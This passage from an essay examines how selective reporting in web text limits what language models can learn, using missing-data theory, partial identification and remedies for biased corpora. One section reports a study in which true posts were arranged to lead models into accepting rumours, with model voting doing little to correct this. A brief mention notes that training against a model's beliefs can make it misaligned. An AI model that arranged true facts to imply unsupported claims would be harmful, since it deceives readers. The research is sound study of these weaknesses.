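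*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) proves a related limit on how often any system can infer a speaker's meaning from an utterance alone, even after unlimited training. Its example, from Wittgenstein, is a builder who shouts "Slab!" to ask a coworker to bring him one. If the shout fits four equally likely requests, someone who has only the word can pick the right one at most a quarter of the time. Long documents often supply the missing context, so the limit matters most for brief remarks between people who can see the same things.

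### What missing cases can hide

Patients who don't post count as missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore why data are missing. The main condition is that they are "missing at random". Roughly, this means that a value's chance of going missing doesn't depend on the value itself, once the analyst has accounted for everything observed. If a server crash deletes a random half of a patient forum, the remaining posts are still a fair sample of the forum, but posts from people who write only when they get a rash are not a fair sample of patients. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, complain that researchers use the term inconsistently. Manski's definition is stricter than Rubin's, but the rash posts fail both.

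Economists encountered this problem in wage data. A woman takes a job if it pays more than her time at home is worth to her, so surveys record the wages of women who work but not what the others would have earned. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) showed how to correct for this under certain assumptions. The analyst estimates each woman's chance of being in the sample, uses it to calculate the expected distortion, and includes that in the analysis. Among American women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found that selection distorted estimates of how much women work, but he found little sign that it distorted estimates of hourly wages. Selection can therefore be strong without biasing every conclusion.

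Heckman's method needs some information about the people whose wages are missing. A survey that also covers women without jobs provides it, and he calls such a sample censored. He calls a sample truncated if the data give no way to estimate anyone's chance of being included. Most web text is truncated in this sense. For example, a forum shows who wrote about a drug, but not how many others took it and wrote nothing.

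Even when researchers know how many cases are missing, they may be able to give only a range for the truth. Suppose that 1,000 patients receive a treatment, 400 report the result, and 280 of those, or 70 percent, say they improved. If u is the share of silent patients who improved, then

true rate = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × u

The reports contain no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true rate could be anything from 28 to 88 percent. This range is 60 percentage points wide because 60 percent of patients didn't report. Collecting ten times as many reports wouldn't narrow it if the same share of patients stayed silent. Anyone who answers "70 percent" is assuming that the silent patients did as well as those who reported.

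For the drug that causes a rash, the range is nearly useless. One percent of patients report a rash and nobody else reports anything, so the true rate could be anything from 1 to 100 percent. A corpus usually doesn't even include the number of patients, and without that number the range can't be calculated.

The statistician William Cochran dismissed a similar worst-case calculation in 1977 because the ranges it produced were too wide to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should report wide ranges when that is all the evidence supports. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible ranges. A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If a treatment is worth giving whenever it helps at least a quarter of patients, then knowing it helps between 28 and 88 percent is enough to justify giving it.

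### Narrowing the range

Knowing something about who reports can narrow the range a lot. The table continues the example of the 1,000 patients.

| What is known about reporting | Possible true rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28–88% |
| Patients who improved were at least as likely to report | 28–70% |
| Patients who improved were exactly twice as likely to report | 54% |
| Improvement made no difference to reporting | 70% |

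Knowing why data are missing can also help. In *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, Jiang and Ding (2018) studied how common HIV was in Malawi, where some people's test results were missing, and used the different types of missing data to narrow the worst-case range. Somebody who was away on the day of a test, for instance, may be more like the people tested than somebody who refused.

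Combining sources that select in different ways can narrow the range of possible values. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose incomplete records put their patients' chance of survival at 40 to 70 percent, 20 to 60 percent, and 50 to 100 percent. If the true chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50 and 60 percent. The first doctor's range is the narrowest, but the other two give the same result without it. For web text, one new kind of source may therefore narrow the range more than a thousand extra pages of a familiar kind, if both describe the same thing.

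Text can also contain indirect evidence of how common something is. If 10 percent of patients have a rash, a nurse is more likely to complain online about seeing it every day, and a pharmacist to write that the usual cream has sold out, than if fewer did. Larger models could learn the colour of bananas from similar indirect evidence, even though text rarely states it. But nurses and pharmacists also write more when something is unusual, so estimating how common the rash is from their posts still requires an assumption about what they choose to write about.

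Taking a vote among several language models doesn't solve the problem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies how well a panel of models can estimate how common something is when their errors may be correlated in any way. Without further restrictions, the models' answers are consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100 percent. This holds even under some mild assumptions that models are more likely to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct. It helps to calibrate the models against cases where the truth is known from another source.

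The best remedy is a record that is kept whatever happens, such as the railway's log of arrivals, a register of births and deaths, or hourly thermometer readings. A register of planned studies is only a partial remedy, because it shows how many results are missing but not what they were. Automatic records can also have gaps that depend on the value being measured. If the worst floods wash away the river gauge, the highest readings will be missing.

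### What can be worked out from text

Some people conclude that a model can't know more than its corpus. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to support them. Let X be a fact about the world, Y a text that depends on it, and Z anything computed from Y alone. If I measures how much information one thing carries about another, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The posts about the rash carry no information about which of the two worlds they came from, so nothing computed from them does either. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the theorem to models that train on text they have generated. This text adds no information about the world unless something outside the model, such as a program that checks answers, contributes some. Using randomness to make the text more varied doesn't change this.

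But the theorem doesn't account for how hard it is to extract the information. The axioms of arithmetic imply every theorem provable from them, yet someone who learns the axioms doesn't automatically know the theorems. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) argues that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power, and proposes a measure of how much structure such a learner can find in data.

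A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about where a function closely linked to the prime numbers equals zero. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. He made it with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, so Claude can't have copied it from the corpus.

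The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. The title of Aaronson's post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mocks a 2021 phrase that dismisses language models as mimics.

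Mathematicians had long written that the Riemann Hypothesis was probably true, so the corpus contained the hypothesis but lacked a proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a fair point about this proof, but many other results needed much less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta* report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them produced with a single prompt each.

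These results show that a model can derive truths that its corpus doesn't state, at least where they follow from what the corpus contains. According to a number theorist quoted in *Quanta*, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. People had already written down the mathematics it needed, and a computer could check the proof that Claude and Alpöge built from it. The check didn't depend on how many web pages agreed with the result or whether anyone could read the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the written version at about 60,000 pages.

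A theorem is true in every world where the axioms that imply it are true. The two worlds with the rash have all the same posts but different answers, so reasoning from the posts can't determine which answer is right. Reasoning can still rule out some possibilities about observed facts. If 60 pages repeat a misprint that a mayor opened the village bridge in 1847, a page that gives his year of birth as 1840 shows that they are wrong, but not that the right year was 1874.

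A model might work out from a drug's chemistry that it probably irritates the skin, and might design a good trial to find out. But it can't deduce how many patients had a rash and didn't report it. An estimate of how many have a rash is also harder to check than a proof, because somebody has to examine patients, whereas a computer can check a proof without new observations.

### True statements that mislead

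Reasoning can also lead a model from true statements to a conclusion they don't support. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested this with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. They had a model select true reports, arrange them into a series of posts that hinted at a rumour, and check the posts against the sources. None of the posts presented the rumour as fact. Other models read the posts, summarised what had happened, and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour.

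Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of the rumours. During the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney, for example, some posts mentioned hostages and another gave a count of 13 people. One model inferred that there were 13 hostages, though nothing established that everyone counted was a hostage.

Review by other models helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority still accepted 60 to 75 percent of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model that read the posts and all five reports accepted 58 to 70 percent. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence, as with the eleven copies of one source.

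These figures measure how often the models accepted something the posts hadn't established, not how often they were wrong about the world, since some of the rumours may have been true. The arrangement also mattered. For one of the events, the full procedure persuaded the models 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for posts that a single model wrote from one prompt. Nobody directs ordinary selection on the web in this way, and the experiment tested posts in a prompt, not training text. Still, content bias also favours fragments that make a good story, even if nobody intends the result.

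Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns a model when posts promote a claim but no single post directly establishes it. The warnings raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, in comparison feeds about claims that weren't rumours, the monitor found a post that established the claim only 39 percent of the time. A strict version of this check would therefore cast doubt on many sound conclusions that require combining two facts.

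### Remedies compared

Developers have several ways to make a model's knowledge more accurate. Which one helps depends on why the truth is underrepresented.

| Remedy | Absent truths | Outnumbered truths | Misweighted truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing false documents | No | Yes, if developers can recognise them | No, if the documents are accurate |
| Weighting sources | No | Yes, if the weights track accuracy | Only if the weights correct for selection |
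| Commissioning new data | Yes, if somebody thinks to ask | Yes, if the weight is sufficient | Yes, if the sample is fair |
| Retrieving pages from the web | Only if the web has them | Sometimes | Only if it finds a complete record |
| Training on checked outcomes | Only if somebody recorded them | Yes | Yes, if the outcomes are a fair sample |
| Running new experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the cases studied |

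Removing false documents would work well against the eggshell myth if developers could separate the pages that endorse it from those that debunk it. Labelling the documents as false is less effective. In the experiments in *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained on clearly marked false documents still absorbed the false claims, and warnings reduced the effect only for the most outrageous ones. Tian and Rizoiu found that adding corrections can fix a model's answers without fixing its decisions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its beliefs can make it misaligned, meaning it acts in ways its developers don't intend. That experiment used false claims, but a true correction also contradicts what a model believes if it has learned the myth, so developers should check for the same effect.

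Giving more weight to accurate sources could help keep the gardener's report from being outweighed by lists of tips. It would not correct the impression that the commuter train is usually late, because all the posts about delays are accurate. The train is late one day in twenty, but nine posts in ten describe a delay, so a late day produces 171 times as many posts as a punctual one. Each post about a punctual day would therefore need 171 times the weight of a post about a delay, and nobody could calculate that figure without the railway's log. Reweighting also can't add days that no one posted about. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned to favour a reliable source, but they had separate answers to compare it with.

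Commissioning data is a cheap way to tell the two worlds with the rash apart. If researchers ask 500 randomly chosen patients, about 50 will report a rash in one world and about five in the other. Those 500 answers are better evidence of the true rate than a million volunteered posts. Even if only 300 of the patients answer and 30 of them report a rash, the share of the 500 with a rash must be between 6 and 46 percent, which makes a true rate of 1 percent very unlikely. Crowdworkers also described things that captions usually omit when the instructions asked for them. But researchers have to know what to ask, so they won't commission data on a side effect they don't suspect.

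A model that uses retrieval searches for documents while it answers. It can find pages that a filter discarded or that appeared after training, and in the study by Wright and colleagues, retrieval widened the range of claims that models made. But a web search can't find a claim that isn't on the web, and the retrieved pages may share the biases of the training data. Retrieval helps most when it leads to a different kind of source, such as the railway's published log.

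Training on checked outcomes can overcome a popular error because the reward doesn't depend on how many pages repeat it. If a model is scored on its predictions of how many lettuces survive slugs, training can correct the myth that eggshells protect them. In biology, this kind of training improved models' calibration on kinds of experiment they hadn't trained on. However, whether an outcome is recorded can depend on what it was. If only patients who recover return to the clinic, a model trained on the clinic's records will predict that nearly everyone recovers.

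An experiment can reveal a truth that nobody knew, let alone put on the web, but half of the relevant outcomes are still missing. Suppose the gardener puts eggshells around 50 of her 100 lettuces, choosing them however she likes, and slugs eat 30 of those 50. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the other 50 with eggshells, so if she had put eggshells around all 100, slugs might have eaten anywhere from 30 to 80. If she instead tosses a coin for each lettuce, the missing outcomes are missing at random, and about 60 is a reasonable estimate.

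Manski thinks an ideal randomised experiment is perhaps the only case in which scientists agree that this assumption is highly credible. The estimate also requires that protecting one lettuce doesn't affect the others, which may not hold if slugs avoid the eggshells and eat a neighbouring lettuce instead. The result describes one garden in one spring, so applying it to a drier garden requires another trial or a good reason to think the slugs there behave the same way.
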